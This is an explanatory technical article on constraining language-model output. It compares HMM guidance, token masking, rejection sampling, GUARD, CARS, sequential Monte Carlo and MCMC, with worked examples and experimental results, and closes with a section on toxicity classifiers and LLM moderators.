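FUDGE also multiplies the next-token probabilities by an estimate of how likely the finished text is to meet the constraint, but this estimate comes from a trained classifier. The classifier may give a small positive score to a token that makes the constraint impossible to meet, so FUDGE has no strict guarantee.

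In a second test, Zhang and colleagues asked for story passages that contained one to three key phrases and fell within a given length range. They compared Ctrl-G on a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4, which got the constraints in its prompt. People rated the writing from 1 to 5 without knowing the constraints.

| Task | System | Met both constraints | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue a story | GPT-4 | 59% | 4.26 |
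| Continue a story | Ctrl-G | 100% | 3.96 |
| Fill a gap in a story | GPT-4 | 27% | 3.10 |
| Fill a gap in a story | Ctrl-G | 100% | 3.59 |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations, as expected from a much larger model. Ctrl-G filled gaps better because its automaton included the text after the gap, so the HMM could steer generation towards it. The systems generated 128 candidates for every passage and kept the most probable one, which takes a lot of compute and makes the output less like ordinary samples.

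Later work kept the perfect satisfaction rate and tried to improve the HMM. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, show how little an HMM's predictions depend on context. When a sentence began with someone firing either a coach or an employee "after just one", their HMM predicted nearly the same next words in both cases, although "season" fits the coach far better. They also prove that an HMM can retain only as much about the preceding text as its hidden state can hold, which is at most 15 bits for 32,768 states.

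The remedy uses the language model's own internal representation of the text to estimate the current hidden state, and uses the HMM only to look ahead. On CommonGen, this raised BLEU-4 from 29.0, which is also GeLaTo's score, to 32.1, again with 100% constraint satisfaction. Ctrl-G had already reached 31.5, so the improvement over it is small. The method slowed generation by only 14% in a test on GPT-2, but that test was about toxicity, not keywords.

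Sun and Meel address a different weakness, the size of the automaton. Suppose that at least one of 20 keywords has to occur exactly once. A deterministic automaton has to track whether each keyword has occurred never, once or more often, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states for the same token, and it accepts a text if any sequence of choices leads to acceptance. It can track a single keyword chosen at the start, so its size grows only in proportion to the number of keywords. But several sequences of choices can accept the same text, and the program must not count that text twice. Sun and Meel's system, NFA-LM, solves this by estimating the chance of success from random samples.

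They tested it on 500 constraints of this kind, with a limit of 256 seconds per text:

| System | Met the constraint | Average time | Quality (1 to 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, prompt only | 61.2% | 1.9 s | 2.93 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, prompt only | 45.4% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| Gemma 4 E2B with XGrammar | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Gemma 4 E2B with Ctrl-G | 43.4% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| Gemma 4 E2B with NFA-LM | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

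Ctrl-G failed here only when it ran out of time or memory and returned no text. The quality scores cover only successful texts, so Ctrl-G's average comes mostly from the smaller constraints. GPT-5.6 Luna gave all the scores, including those for its own texts. The gap between XGrammar and NFA-LM is still informative because both used the same model and succeeded on all 500 constraints, but only NFA-LM planned ahead.

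Other researchers have extended the approach to more kinds of constraints and models. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) adds a stack to the automaton, which lets it match nested brackets to any depth. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) uses automata with diffusion language models, which don't have to generate text from left to right.

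### Strict satisfaction, approximate distribution

Ctrl-G never returns text that violates its constraints, even if its HMM is bad. If no continuation after a token can satisfy the automaton, Ctrl-G multiplies that token's probability by exactly zero, which removes it. The HMM's quality affects only the sizes of the nonzero multipliers. Replacing them all with 1 would turn Ctrl-G into a mask that counts the remaining tokens. It would still satisfy every constraint, but it would put a required word such as "park" at the end of an unrelated sentence.

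The same numbers determine how closely the output follows the target distribution, and the only proven bound on their error, by Sun and Meel, covers just the difference between their estimates and exact guidance by the same HMM. If each estimate is within a fraction ε of the exact value, the total variation distance between the two output distributions is at most *n*ε for a text of *n* tokens. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of texts, so it can never exceed 1. With their settings of ε = .1 and up to 64 tokens, the bound is 6.4, which is too large to be informative. The estimates were much better in practice, with a largest error of about .003 in the 232 cases where Sun and Meel could calculate the exact values. They state that their guarantee doesn't cover the gap between the HMM and the language model.

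Guaranteeing that the output satisfies a constraint also depends on the token limit. Ctrl-G fills in its table for a fixed maximum length. If the table allows 200 tokens and the server stops at 150, a required word may still be missing. An ordinary mask doesn't count tokens. When Dang and colleagues had a model write function calls in JSON within 128 tokens, with four drafts in parallel, 95.3% of the outputs satisfied the constraint under an ordinary mask. With a mask that counts the remaining tokens, all of them did, with a 10% slowdown compared with ordinary generation.

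Truncated sampling, such as drawing only from the top 50 tokens, can also break the constraint. If the program truncates before masking, the mask may remove all 50 tokens and leave nothing to draw. If the program then falls back on the original probabilities, it may draw a forbidden token. Masking first avoids this because at least one valid token always remains.

The guarantee covers only what the automaton accepts. If a developer bans a token sequence instead of a string, or forgets an inflection, the program will enforce the faulty rule exactly as written.

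### Blocking words in a game of Taboo

*Don't Say It!* tests several of these methods on the same task. The researchers copied 194 cards from an Italian edition of Taboo. A model had to describe each card's target word in at most 30 words so that someone else could guess it. The researchers tried four ways to enforce the card's list of forbidden words:

- The prompt told the model to avoid the forbidden words and any word with the same root.
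- Advance blocking masked every token that matched the beginning of a forbidden stem, from the first step to the last.
- Online backtracking checked each completed word and went back if its stem was on the list.
- Feature steering changed the model's internal activations. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that often correspond to single concepts. They found the feature most active for each forbidden word and pushed the activations away from it.

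A description complied if it did not contain the target word, a forbidden word or a related form. The figures in brackets in the table are the shares of descriptions that contained the target word.

| | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ban | 34.0% (1.5%) | 24.7% (12.9%) | 34.0% (4.1%) |
| Prompt | 91.2% (1.5%) | 72.2% (3.1%) | 97.4% (2.1%) |
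| Advance blocking | 98.5% (1.5%) | 82.5% (17.5%) | 92.3% (7.7%) |
| Online backtracking | 96.4% (3.6%) | 82.0% (17.5%) | 87.1% (12.4%) |
| Feature steering | 55.7% (1.0%) | not tested | not tested |

Advance blocking kept every forbidden word and related form out of every description, but it also blocked many other tokens. It masked an average of 469 tokens per card. For one card, which forbids the phrase "per la miseria", it masked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and articles, because the program treated "per" and "la" as forbidden stems.

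Online backtracking blocks nothing in advance, but with Gemma it also kept out every forbidden word. With GPT-OSS-20B, up to three descriptions per setting still contained a forbidden word or a related form, which a correct backtracking program shouldn't allow. One possible cause is that the program misses the last word of a description, because it checks a word only after detecting its end.

Feature steering did much worse than asking the model to avoid the forbidden words. With steering, nearly a third of the descriptions contained a forbidden word verbatim, which is unsurprising because steering makes a concept less active but doesn't set any token's probability to zero.

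Eight people then tried to guess the targets from the models' descriptions. They guessed 24 of 63 (38.1%) after blocking or backtracking, 9 of 29 (31.0%) after feature steering and 15 of 64 (23.4%) after prompting. With so few guesses, chance could explain the differences. The researchers suggest that prompting makes the descriptions overcautious and vague, while blocking leads to a precise paraphrase. A description that contains the target is also very easy to guess, which favours the methods with more leaks, but leaks can't be the whole explanation. Gemma leaked equally often with prompting and with advance blocking, and when a language model did the guessing, the target was among its ten most likely answers for 11.3% of the prompted descriptions and 17.5% of the blocked ones.

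People were far better at the game than the models. They guessed 85% of the targets from other people's written descriptions and 95% from spontaneous ones, although only 82% of the spontaneous descriptions strictly followed the rules. Some of the models' descriptions were useless. For example, with blocking, Gemma described semolina as a small, often salty drop of liquid, like a tear.

Almost all the remaining failures of the blocking methods were leaks of the target word. Saying the target is cheating in Taboo, but it isn't on the card's list of forbidden words, so it wasn't on the program's list either. The prompt didn't forbid it because the researchers wanted to see how often the models would use it. When a mask removes the most natural words for a description, their probability goes to the remaining words, and the target is often the best of these.

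The prompt had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning, reducing leaks from 12.9% with no ban to 3.1%, even though it mentioned only the other words. Presumably, asking a model to describe a word without certain related words is enough for it to recognise the game. A token mask alone doesn't provide that hint.

Adding the target to the list would stop these leaks, but the list would still be in Italian, so the program would let through an English translation of a forbidden word. A player who understands English could guess the target from that translation. Of the descriptions that people saw, about 6% switched to another language after blocking or backtracking, and 45% did after feature steering.

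## Generating, checking and trying again

Rejection sampling draws complete texts from the base model until one passes the test *b*. Unlike token masks and HMM guidance, it doesn't need the model's next-token probabilities, which many providers don't offer, and it doesn't distort the distribution of texts.

### Why rejection sampling is strict and exact

The method is strict because it can only return texts with *b*(*y*) = 1. This holds for any test that a program can run on a finished text, including tests with no compact automaton, such as a classifier with a threshold.

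Rejection sampling also reproduces the target distribution exactly. The chance that the first draw is a particular text *y* and passes is *a*(*y*) *b*(*y*). The program makes a second draw only if the first one fails, which has a probability of 1 − *Z*, and a third only if the first two fail. Adding up all the ways to return *y* gives

*p*(*y*) = *a*(*y*) *b*(*y*) × (1 + (1 − *Z*) + (1 − *Z*)² + …) = *a*(*y*) *b*(*y*) / *Z*

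because the series in brackets adds up to 1/*Z*. This is the formula for *g*(*y*). In the example with A and B, a first draw is an acceptable text that opens with A 5% of the time and one that opens with B 45% of the time. The other half of the draws fail, and repeating them doubles both figures to the target's 10% and 90%.

The proof assumes that the program samples from the unaltered base model. If it uses a low temperature or only the top 50 tokens, the output follows the target distribution of that altered model instead. Kim and colleagues therefore sample at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary.

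Rejection sampling is unbiased if it keeps drawing until a text passes. Pachet and Roy list it among the practical methods whose samples are biased, which is true of versions that give up early and return a failing text. The method avoids their hardness result because it never has to calculate *Z* or a survival probability, but it needs a large number of draws instead.

### What it costs

Each draw passes with probability *Z*, so the average number of draws is 1/*Z*. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with 30-token texts that had to contain "amazing", the base model's acceptance rate was .0023. This means an average of 435 draws, or about 13,000 tokens, for one text of 30 tokens. The number varies a lot from one text to the next, since the chance that *n* draws all fail is (1 − *Z*)ⁿ:

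| Draws | Chance that all of them fail |
| --- | --- |
| 128 | 74% |
| 435 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row is the largest number of drafts that OpenAI's API can return for one request.

Rejection sampling takes little extra compute when the base model rarely fails. If one draft in 1,000 contains a word on the children's list, the app needs an average of 1.001 drafts per story. The program can also abandon a draft at the first forbidden word, since no continuation can pass. This doesn't change the distribution of the output.

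However, an average acceptance rate can hide requests that need many drafts, which may include a child's request for a rude rhyme. Suppose that half of the requests have an acceptance rate of .99 and the other half .01. The average rate is .5, which suggests two drafts per request, but the actual average is about 50 drafts.

### When the budget runs out

A real service has to limit the number of drafts. If they all fail, the program can abstain, which keeps the guarantee, or return a text that fails, which breaks it. With a limit of 1,000 drafts for "amazing", all of them fail for 10% of texts.

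Abstaining doesn't change the relative probabilities of the texts that the program returns. With a limit of *n* drafts, the series in the proof has only *n* terms, but its sum is still the same factor for every text. Abstentions do affect some users more than others. With a limit of 100 drafts, the program would abstain on 37% of the requests with an acceptance rate of .01 and on almost none of the others.

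A developer can replace the empty answer with a sentence written and checked in advance, such as "This is the Arc lamp". The output is still strict, but if the program abstains on 10% of requests, one description in ten will be that sentence.

Best-of-*n* always returns a text. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines it as drawing *n* texts and returning the one with the highest score, choosing at random between ties. If the score is pass or fail, this is rejection sampling with a limit of *n* drafts, except that it returns a failing text when every draft fails. If the score comes from a toxicity classifier, it returns the reply with the lowest predicted toxicity, even if that is above the threshold.

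Best-of-*n* can also change the output more than the constraint requires, because it picks a reply that scores 0.01 over one that scores 0.2 even if both pass. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.84 nats for 16 drafts. If 99% of replies pass, rejection sampling diverges by only 0.01 nats.

The highest score among many drafts is more likely to be a classifier error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a winner's curse and reduces it by choosing among the drafts at random, favoring those with higher scores. Neither way of choosing is strict unless the program also tests the chosen draft and abstains if the draft fails.

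### GUARD

Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, reduces the number of rejected drafts. It first trains a second model, the proposal *a*′, to write texts that pass more often, and then applies rejection sampling to the proposal's texts. If *Z*′ is the proposal's acceptance rate, GUARD returns texts with the distribution

*g*′(*y*) = *a*′(*y*) *b*(*y*) / *Z*′

This is strict for the same reason as before. But it matches the target only if the proposal keeps the base model's proportions among the texts that pass. Kim and colleagues' Theorem 2 connects the distortion to the cost:

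KL(*g* ‖ *a*′) = KL(*g* ‖ *g*′) − log(acceptance rate of *a*′)

- KL(*g* ‖ *a*′) is the divergence of the proposal from the target distribution, which training tries to reduce.
- KL(*g* ‖ *g*′) is the distortion that remains in the texts that GUARD returns.
- −log(acceptance rate) measures the cost. It is 0 if every draft passes, 0.69 if half do and 6.07 at a rate of .0023.

The proof uses the fact that *a*′(*y*) = *Z*′ *g*′(*y*) for any text *y* that passes, so log(*g*(*y*) / *a*′(*y*)) = log(*g*(*y*) / *g*′(*y*)) − log *Z*′. Averaging both sides over texts drawn from *g* gives the theorem.

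Neither term on the right can be negative, so each is at most the divergence on the left. If training reduces that divergence to 1 nat, the distortion is at most 1 nat and the acceptance rate is at least about 37%. A developer therefore doesn't need separate training goals for quality and speed.

The theorem also covers two extremes. If the base model is its own proposal, there is no distortion, and rejected drafts account for the whole divergence. A proposal that always writes "This is the Arc lamp" has no drafts rejected, but its distortion is infinite. A fine-tuned proposal avoids infinite distortion because softmax, which also prevents fine-tuning from being strict, leaves it able to write every acceptable text that the base model could.

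Kim and colleagues compare three ways to get a proposal, the simplest of which is to add an instruction to the prompt. Another is to draw texts from the base model and fine-tune it on those that pass, but at an acceptance rate of 0.0023, 800,000 draws produce only about 1,800 training texts.

The third, distributional policy gradient, draws its training texts from the current proposal. Each text gets the weight *g*(*y*) / *a*′(*y*) if it passes and zero if it fails. If the proposal generates a text ten times as often as the target distribution would, that text counts for a tenth, so training doesn't reinforce texts just because the proposal generates them often. As the proposal improves, more of its texts pass and training speeds up.

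Progress is slow at first because hardly any texts pass. Kim and colleagues therefore begin with 10,000 drafts from a prompted model, fine-tune on the ones that pass and then switch to the third method. This combination worked best.

### Two experiments with GUARD

In the first experiment, Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, had to include "amazing" in 30 tokens. In the second, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on five-sentence stories had to give a sad story a happy ending. Kim and colleagues supplied the first two sentences, for example about an uncle who can't afford health care and falls ill. The story passed if a classifier scored its last sentence above .98 for joy.

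| | "Amazing" | Happy ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance rate of the base model | .0023 | .005 |
| Acceptance rate with GUARD | .416 | .306 |
| Average drafts per text, base model | 435 | 200 |
| Average drafts per text, GUARD | 2.4 | 3.3 |

At GUARD's acceptance rate for "amazing", all 20 drafts would fail for only about one text in 47,000, so a limit of 20 drafts would rarely lead to abstention.

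The distortion in the first experiment was 0.633 nats, about a tenth of the 6.06 nats for the rule that adds "amazing" at the end when it is missing. If the acceptance rate and the distortion come from the same trained proposal, Theorem 2 implies that the proposal's divergence from the target is about 1.5 nats, compared with 6.07 for the base model.

The second experiment involves a constraint that Ctrl-G can't handle, because no compact automaton can recognise a joyful sentence. Such a test can miss inconsistencies in a story. One accepted story, about a badly behaved boy, ends by saying that a gift has made a huge difference to the narrator's son, although nobody gives anyone a gift earlier in the story.

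GUARD requires access to the weights and a training run for each constraint, whereas Ctrl-G can use the same HMM for all of them. Training for "amazing" uses 800,000 drafts and saves about 433 drafts per text, so GUARD needs fewer drafts overall after roughly 1,850 texts, not counting the computation for training itself. This could suit a service that applies one rule to millions of texts. A shop with thousands of product names would have to train a proposal for each name or find a way to train one for all of them, which Kim and colleagues didn't test.

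### Prompted proposals

Adding an instruction gave a high acceptance rate for "amazing" without any training, but the texts that passed were more alike than they should have been. Kim and colleagues measured how much the texts in a sample overlap with each other, where higher figures mean less variety:

| | Target distribution | Trained proposal | Prompted proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap in two-word sequences | .315 | .342 | .438 |
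| Overlap in five-word sequences | .032 | .040 | .156 |
| Similarity in meaning | .365 | .372 | .488 |

In the target distribution and with the trained proposal, "amazing" appeared fairly evenly throughout the text. With the prompted proposal, it clustered near the beginning, and the texts tended to be generic. The same happened with "restaurant" and "world". In the other experiment, prompted stories turned cheerful too abruptly.

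Rejection only removes texts that fail, so it can't restore a kind of acceptable text that the instruction has made rare. In the terms of Theorem 2, a prompted proposal has low cost and high distortion.

For the shop, the easiest strict method is still to ask for the product name, check that it appears and try again if it doesn't. This works through an ordinary API. Many of the descriptions might open with the name, although current models may follow the instruction less crudely than Gemma-2B and GPT-2, which are small and old. Whether such openings count as distortion depends on which model the shop takes as its base. If it likes the descriptions that the prompted model writes, it can treat that model as the base, and rejection sampling then produces the acceptable descriptions in exactly the same relative proportions as that model does.

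### Recording failures

Ordinary rejection sampling can draw the same failing text many times. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) introduces CARS, which avoids this by recording failures and removing their probability from later draws.

The CARS paper gives the example of a model that has to write sums of the digits 0 and 1, such as 1+0+1. Suppose it writes 0++, which can't become a valid sum whatever comes next. An older method, adaptive rejection sampling, would record that 0++ is invalid and never draw it again. CARS also records every other invalid token that the model could have written at each step leading to 0++.

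| Text so far | Probability of reaching it | Probability that the next token is invalid | Total probability removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (nothing) | 1 | .30 | .30 |
| 0 | .45 | .55 | .25 |
| 0+ | .20 | .45 | .09 |

The older method removes only the .09 in the last row. CARS removes .64 in total, which makes every remaining text 2.8 times as likely on the next draw.

CARS stores the invalid beginnings in a tree. For each beginning *u* in the tree, it keeps a number *p*(*u*), the probability that the base model avoids all recorded failures if it continues from *u*. It then draws the next token *v* with probability

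*a*(*v* | *u*) × *p*(*u*, then *v*) / *p*(*u*)

This is the exact rule for the target distribution with *p* in place of the survival probability *h*. Since CARS has recorded only some of the failures, *p* is never lower than *h*, and *p* gets closer to *h* as the tree grows.

In the A/B example, suppose the first draw is A followed by the forbidden word. CARS records the failure, which lowers *p* from 1 to .1 after A and from 1 to .55 at the start. The probability that the next draw opens with A is then .5 × .1 / .55, or about 9%, whereas a mask would leave it at 50%. Once a draw opens with B, CARS also records that the forbidden word is invalid after B, even if that draw passed. Then *p* is .5 at the start, 10% of draws open with A, and every draw passes.

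Parys and colleagues prove that CARS follows the target distribution exactly, however much it has recorded. The tree contains only invalid text, so no acceptable text ever loses probability. The probability of drawing an acceptable text *y* is *a*(*y*) divided by the value of *p* at the start. This divisor is the same for every acceptable text, so their relative probabilities stay correct. As the tree grows, the divisor can only fall, so the acceptance rate can only rise.

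CARS was much faster than ordinary rejection sampling in experiments. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to write 100 valid XML files in at most 2,000 drafts, ordinary and adaptive rejection sampling both ran out of drafts, while CARS needed about 440. For database queries, CARS needed 1.11 drafts on average, compared with 2.06 for ordinary rejection sampling. 57.8% of the queries written with CARS gave the right result, compared with 52.5% of those written under a mask, so the mask's distortion made some answers wrong.

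CARS needs next-token probabilities and a checker that can tell whether an unfinished text can still pass. Each tree is valid for only one prompt, because a different prompt changes the probabilities. CARS is therefore most useful for drawing many texts from the same prompt. Trees typically took up a few hundred megabytes, but one reached 285 gigabytes. A developer can stop the tree from growing at any time without losing exactness. Parys and colleagues prove that later draws remove no more probability on average than earlier ones, so stopping the tree's growth after the first hundred or so draws often loses little efficiency.

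### Forbidden words and required words

CARS works well for a forbidden word if many drafts reach the same point where the word is likely. In an earlier example, a model answered "Paris" 97% of the time when asked for the capital of France. If "Paris" is a single token, CARS needs only one draft to rule out every answer that begins with it, which raises the acceptance rate from 3% to nearly 100%.

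Two drafts of a long story usually differ after a few words, so a failure in one gives little information about the next. But a long story rarely needs any particular word, so ordinary rejection sampling already takes little compute.

Requiring a word is much harder because a text without it can still become valid until it ends or runs out of room. After 29 of 30 tokens without "amazing", CARS can rule out almost every possible 30th token, but only after those exact 29 tokens. If each of the 29 had a probability of 1/2, the sequence would have a probability of about two in a billion. A thousand failed drafts would then remove only about two millionths of the total probability, and the acceptance rate would still be .0023.

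Parys and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a token must appear at position 20. They also tried to generate database test scripts that had to contain a particular timeout setting, which the model almost never wrote. Out of 2,000 drafts, ordinary rejection sampling accepted none and CARS accepted fewer than 0.1%. They recommend approximate methods for such cases.

### Weighting masked texts

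The approximate methods usually start from masked texts, which always pass the check, and then correct the distortion that masking causes. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard correction, importance sampling. At each step, the program records the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows, and it multiplies these totals to get the text's weight. A low weight means the mask removed a lot of probability, so the text is more common under the mask than it should be. The program generates several masked texts and picks one at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

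In the A/B example, a text that opens with A has a weight of .1, and one that opens with B has a weight of .9. If the program generates two masked texts, both open with A a quarter of the time, and it has to return A. Half of the time, there is one of each, and it picks A with a probability of .1. So it returns A 30% of the time, which is better than the mask's 50% but still far from the target's 10%. With ten masked texts, it returns A 11.8% of the time.

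*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) and *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) both note that such an estimate is, in statistical terms, consistent but biased. It approaches the target as the number of texts grows, but it is slightly off for any fixed number because sometimes all of the texts are of the kind that the mask favours.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

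Importance sampling wastes work if a text goes wrong early, since the program finishes the text before it uses the weight. Sequential Monte Carlo uses the weights while the model is still writing:

1. The program starts several texts at once, known as particles, and adds one token to each under the mask.
2. It multiplies each particle's weight by the total probability of the tokens that the mask allowed.
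3. If a few particles hold most of the weight, it draws a new set from the old one according to the weights and then makes the weights equal.

The third step, resampling, tends to drop particles with low weights and copy those with high ones. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) describes it as moving computation from less promising partial texts to more promising ones. Programs often decide when to resample by scaling the weights to add up to 1 and then calculating the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses ten particles and resamples when the effective sample size falls below a third of that, or about 3.3. If one particle has 91% of the weight and the other nine have 1% each, the effective sample size is about 1.2, so the program resamples.

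Lipkin and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a ban on words of more than five letters. A masked model can write "a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but it can't finish the word "mortgage". The tokens still allowed have very little probability, so the particle's weight drops sharply and the program probably replaces it with a copy of another particle.

When a word is required, however, the mask allows nearly every token until the end of the text, so the weights stay close to 1 and give no early sign that the word will be missing. Dang and colleagues therefore replace the mask with guidance from an HMM, as in Ctrl-G, and use sequential Monte Carlo to correct the HMM's errors. In their tests, which included keyword generation, this combination needed far fewer particles than masking to approach the target.

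Copying also has a drawback. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) points out that the samples are no longer independent, because copies share a history. If the shop takes ten descriptions of a lamp from a single run, several may have the same opening.

A sample is guaranteed to be valid if the mask catches every violation and the text ends before the length limit. *GrammarRL* cuts texts off at 128 tokens and prefers complete texts when it selects the output, but if none are complete, it can only select an unfinished one. To make the method strict in all cases, a developer has to test the selected text and abstain if it fails.

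### Adaptive weighted rejection sampling

An automaton's table makes masking fast for a word list. But if the constraint exists only as code, masking requires running that code on every token in the vocabulary at each step, which can be extremely slow. Lipkin and colleagues' method, AWRS, instead applies rejection sampling to single tokens. It draws a token from the model's probabilities and tests it. If the token fails, AWRS rules it out and draws again. The accepted token has the same distribution as under a mask, and finding it usually takes only two or three tests. In a pattern-matching task, this kind of sampling was about 50 times as fast as masking.

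AWRS also has the same distortion as a mask. Sequential Monte Carlo needs the total probability of the allowed tokens to compute its weights, but AWRS can't calculate this total exactly because it doesn't test every token. It therefore estimates the total by continuing to draw until a second token passes. If *r* is the total probability of the tokens that failed before the first success and *n* is the number of failures before the second success, the estimate is (1 − *r*) / (*n* + 1).

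In the A/B example, the forbidden word has a probability of .9 after A, so the correct total is .1. There are three cases:

| What happens | Probability | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The forbidden word comes up in the first round | .90 | .1 / 2 = .05 |
| It comes up only in the second round | .09 | 1 / 2 = .5 |
| It doesn't come up | .01 | 1 |

None of the estimates is right, but their weighted average is .9 × .05 + .09 × .5 + .01 × 1 = .1, the correct value. Lipkin and colleagues prove that the average is always right, which is enough for sequential Monte Carlo to approach the target as the number of particles grows.

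They tested the methods on several tasks, using versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the average accuracy:

| Task | No constraint | Token-level rejection, no weights | Ten complete drafts, then a check | AWRS with five particles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database queries | 53.0% | 56.9% | 60.0% | 60.8% |
| Data in a required JSON format | 68.3% | 78.1% | 84.5% | 90.3% |
| Formal descriptions of a goal | 3.2% | 18.0% | 20.5% | 52.8% |
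| Text that fits a pattern | 57.0% | 99.3% | 78.1% | 99.0% |

The weights helped most with the descriptions of a goal. They didn't help with the patterns, where the checker could identify exactly which beginnings still had a valid ending, leaving little for the weights to correct.

For the JSON task, accuracy means that the output is valid, so even AWRS produced invalid output about one time in ten. The checker for this task can detect only some violations before the document is complete. A final check would turn these failures into abstentions.

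### Rewriting a valid text

The method of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, which repeatedly rewrites all or part of a masked text, is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC. It improves one text step by step instead of choosing among several. After each rewrite, the program switches from the old text *y* to the new text *y*′ with probability

min(1, *a*(*y*′) *q*(*y* | *y*′) / (*a*(*y*) *q*(*y*′ | *y*)))

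where *q*(*y*′ | *y*) is the probability of getting *y*′ by rewriting *y*. The formula should contain the target probabilities, *g*(*y*′) and *g*(*y*), but since both texts pass, the unknown *Z* cancels out and the base model's probabilities are enough.

Suppose the program rewrites the whole text each time. In the A/B example, the mask produces both texts equally often, so *q* cancels out as well. A proposed switch from A to B always goes ahead, while one from B to A has a probability of .05 / .45, or one in nine, of going ahead. The share of texts that open with A starts at the mask's 50% and falls to 27.8% after one rewrite and 10.03% after nine. Each rewrite reduces the error to four ninths of its previous size, so the error shrinks quickly but never reaches zero.

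There are far more possibilities with real texts, and progress can be slow. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that, compared with masking, ten rewrites of the whole text reduced their measure of divergence by a factor of five on average, while rewriting from a random point reduced it by a factor of two.

Kim and colleagues tried a similar method on "amazing", starting from a proposal with a distortion of about 2 nats. Halving the distortion took ten times as much computing as GUARD, and reducing it to a tenth took 50 times as much. Quasi-rejection sampling, which also rejects some of the acceptable texts that the proposal produces too often, took 1.36 times as much computing as GUARD to halve the distortion and almost ten times as much to reduce it to a tenth. These figures are based only on where "amazing" appeared in the text, so they may miss other distortions.

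Parys and colleagues object that neither sequential Monte Carlo nor MCMC has a principled way to decide how many particles or rewrites are enough. In the A/B example, we can see that nine rewrites are enough because the target is known. With a real model, a developer who stops after nine gets a valid text but can't tell how much of the mask's distortion remains.

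## Steering a model away from toxic text

Rejection sampling works with a toxicity classifier just as it does with a word list, because it only needs a test on the finished text. Steering the model while it writes is harder, because the classifier's score depends on words the model hasn't written yet, and the program has to estimate that score.

### How a toxicity classifier is made

First, people read many texts and label each one as toxic or not, following written instructions. A developer then trains a model to predict these labels, often starting with a model already trained on general text, such as RoBERTa. The trained model gives each text a score, and a high score means that the text resembles the ones that people labelled toxic. Finally, the developer picks a threshold score above which a text counts as toxic.

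Perspective API's classifier learned from labels, so the labelling instructions matter more than the official definition. Jigsaw defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions let people label a comment as toxic if it was either offensive or likely to drive people out, while the definition requires both. People could therefore label a rude joke as toxic even if it was unlikely to make anyone leave.

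The score also depends on how common toxic texts were in the data. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a dataset in which half of the texts were toxic. Suppose the scores are exactly right for this dataset, so that texts scoring .9 include nine toxic ones for every harmless one. In a service where only 2% of replies are toxic, harmless replies are 49 times as common as toxic ones. If the replies otherwise resemble the dataset, those scoring .9 include 9 toxic ones for every 49 harmless ones, so only about 16% of them are toxic.

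### Language models as moderators

Many newer classifiers are language models that read a written policy along with the text. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes how Google's ShieldGemma does this. The model is given the text and the policy, and must answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the text violates the policy. The score is the probability of "Yes", calculated from the logits of those two answers alone. With a logit of 1 for "Yes" and 2 for "No", the score is *e*¹ / (*e*¹ + *e*²), or .27. Chance and Chang count a score above .5 as a violation.

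Developers can change such a policy without training a new classifier. For example, the children's app could forbid stories that mock a character's looks, while a service for adults allows them. Meta's Llama Guard 3 instead comes with 14 hazard categories. It labels a text as safe or unsafe and gives the category if the text is unsafe. The moderator in *LPG* (2026) reads a numbered list of rules and lists the ones that a text violates. It reasons in a short, fixed format because long reasoning would delay the verdict.

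A language model can also consider who wrote a text, whereas Perspective scores each text in isolation. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the prompt can include the writer's profile and recent posts, and the model returns a label, a probability and its reasoning.

### Why a mask can't remove toxicity

Whether a word makes a text toxic depends on the text around it. If a chatbot has written "People like you are the reason I", continuing with "love this town" makes the sentence a compliment, while "left this town" makes it an insult, although "left" is a harmless word. A mask would have to block "left" here and allow it almost everywhere else. A program also can't simply stop at the first hostile phrase, because a story may quote a bully and then show why he was wrong.

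An automaton can't solve this problem because its state has to summarise everything that matters about the text so far. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* explains that there is no known efficient way to update a neural classifier's output after each new token, so the program has to rerun the classifier on the whole text. To find exactly which next tokens still allow an acceptable ending, it would have to score every possible continuation.

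A developer can ban a list of offensive words instead and enforce the ban strictly. But the list is only a stand-in for toxicity, and it fails in both directions:

- "Everyone at the party cheered up when you went home" is an insult without a single listed word.
- "The ass put on a lion's skin and frightened the other animals" is a harmless sentence from a retelling of Aesop, but it contains a word that the reading app bans.

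People sometimes use slurs in a reclaimed way, for example to express pride or friendship. Chance and Chang use 300 social media posts that each contain one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned judged whether each post used the slur in a hostile or a reclaimed way. A blocklist that contains the three slurs blocks all 300 posts, including those with reclaimed uses.

### How researchers measure toxicity

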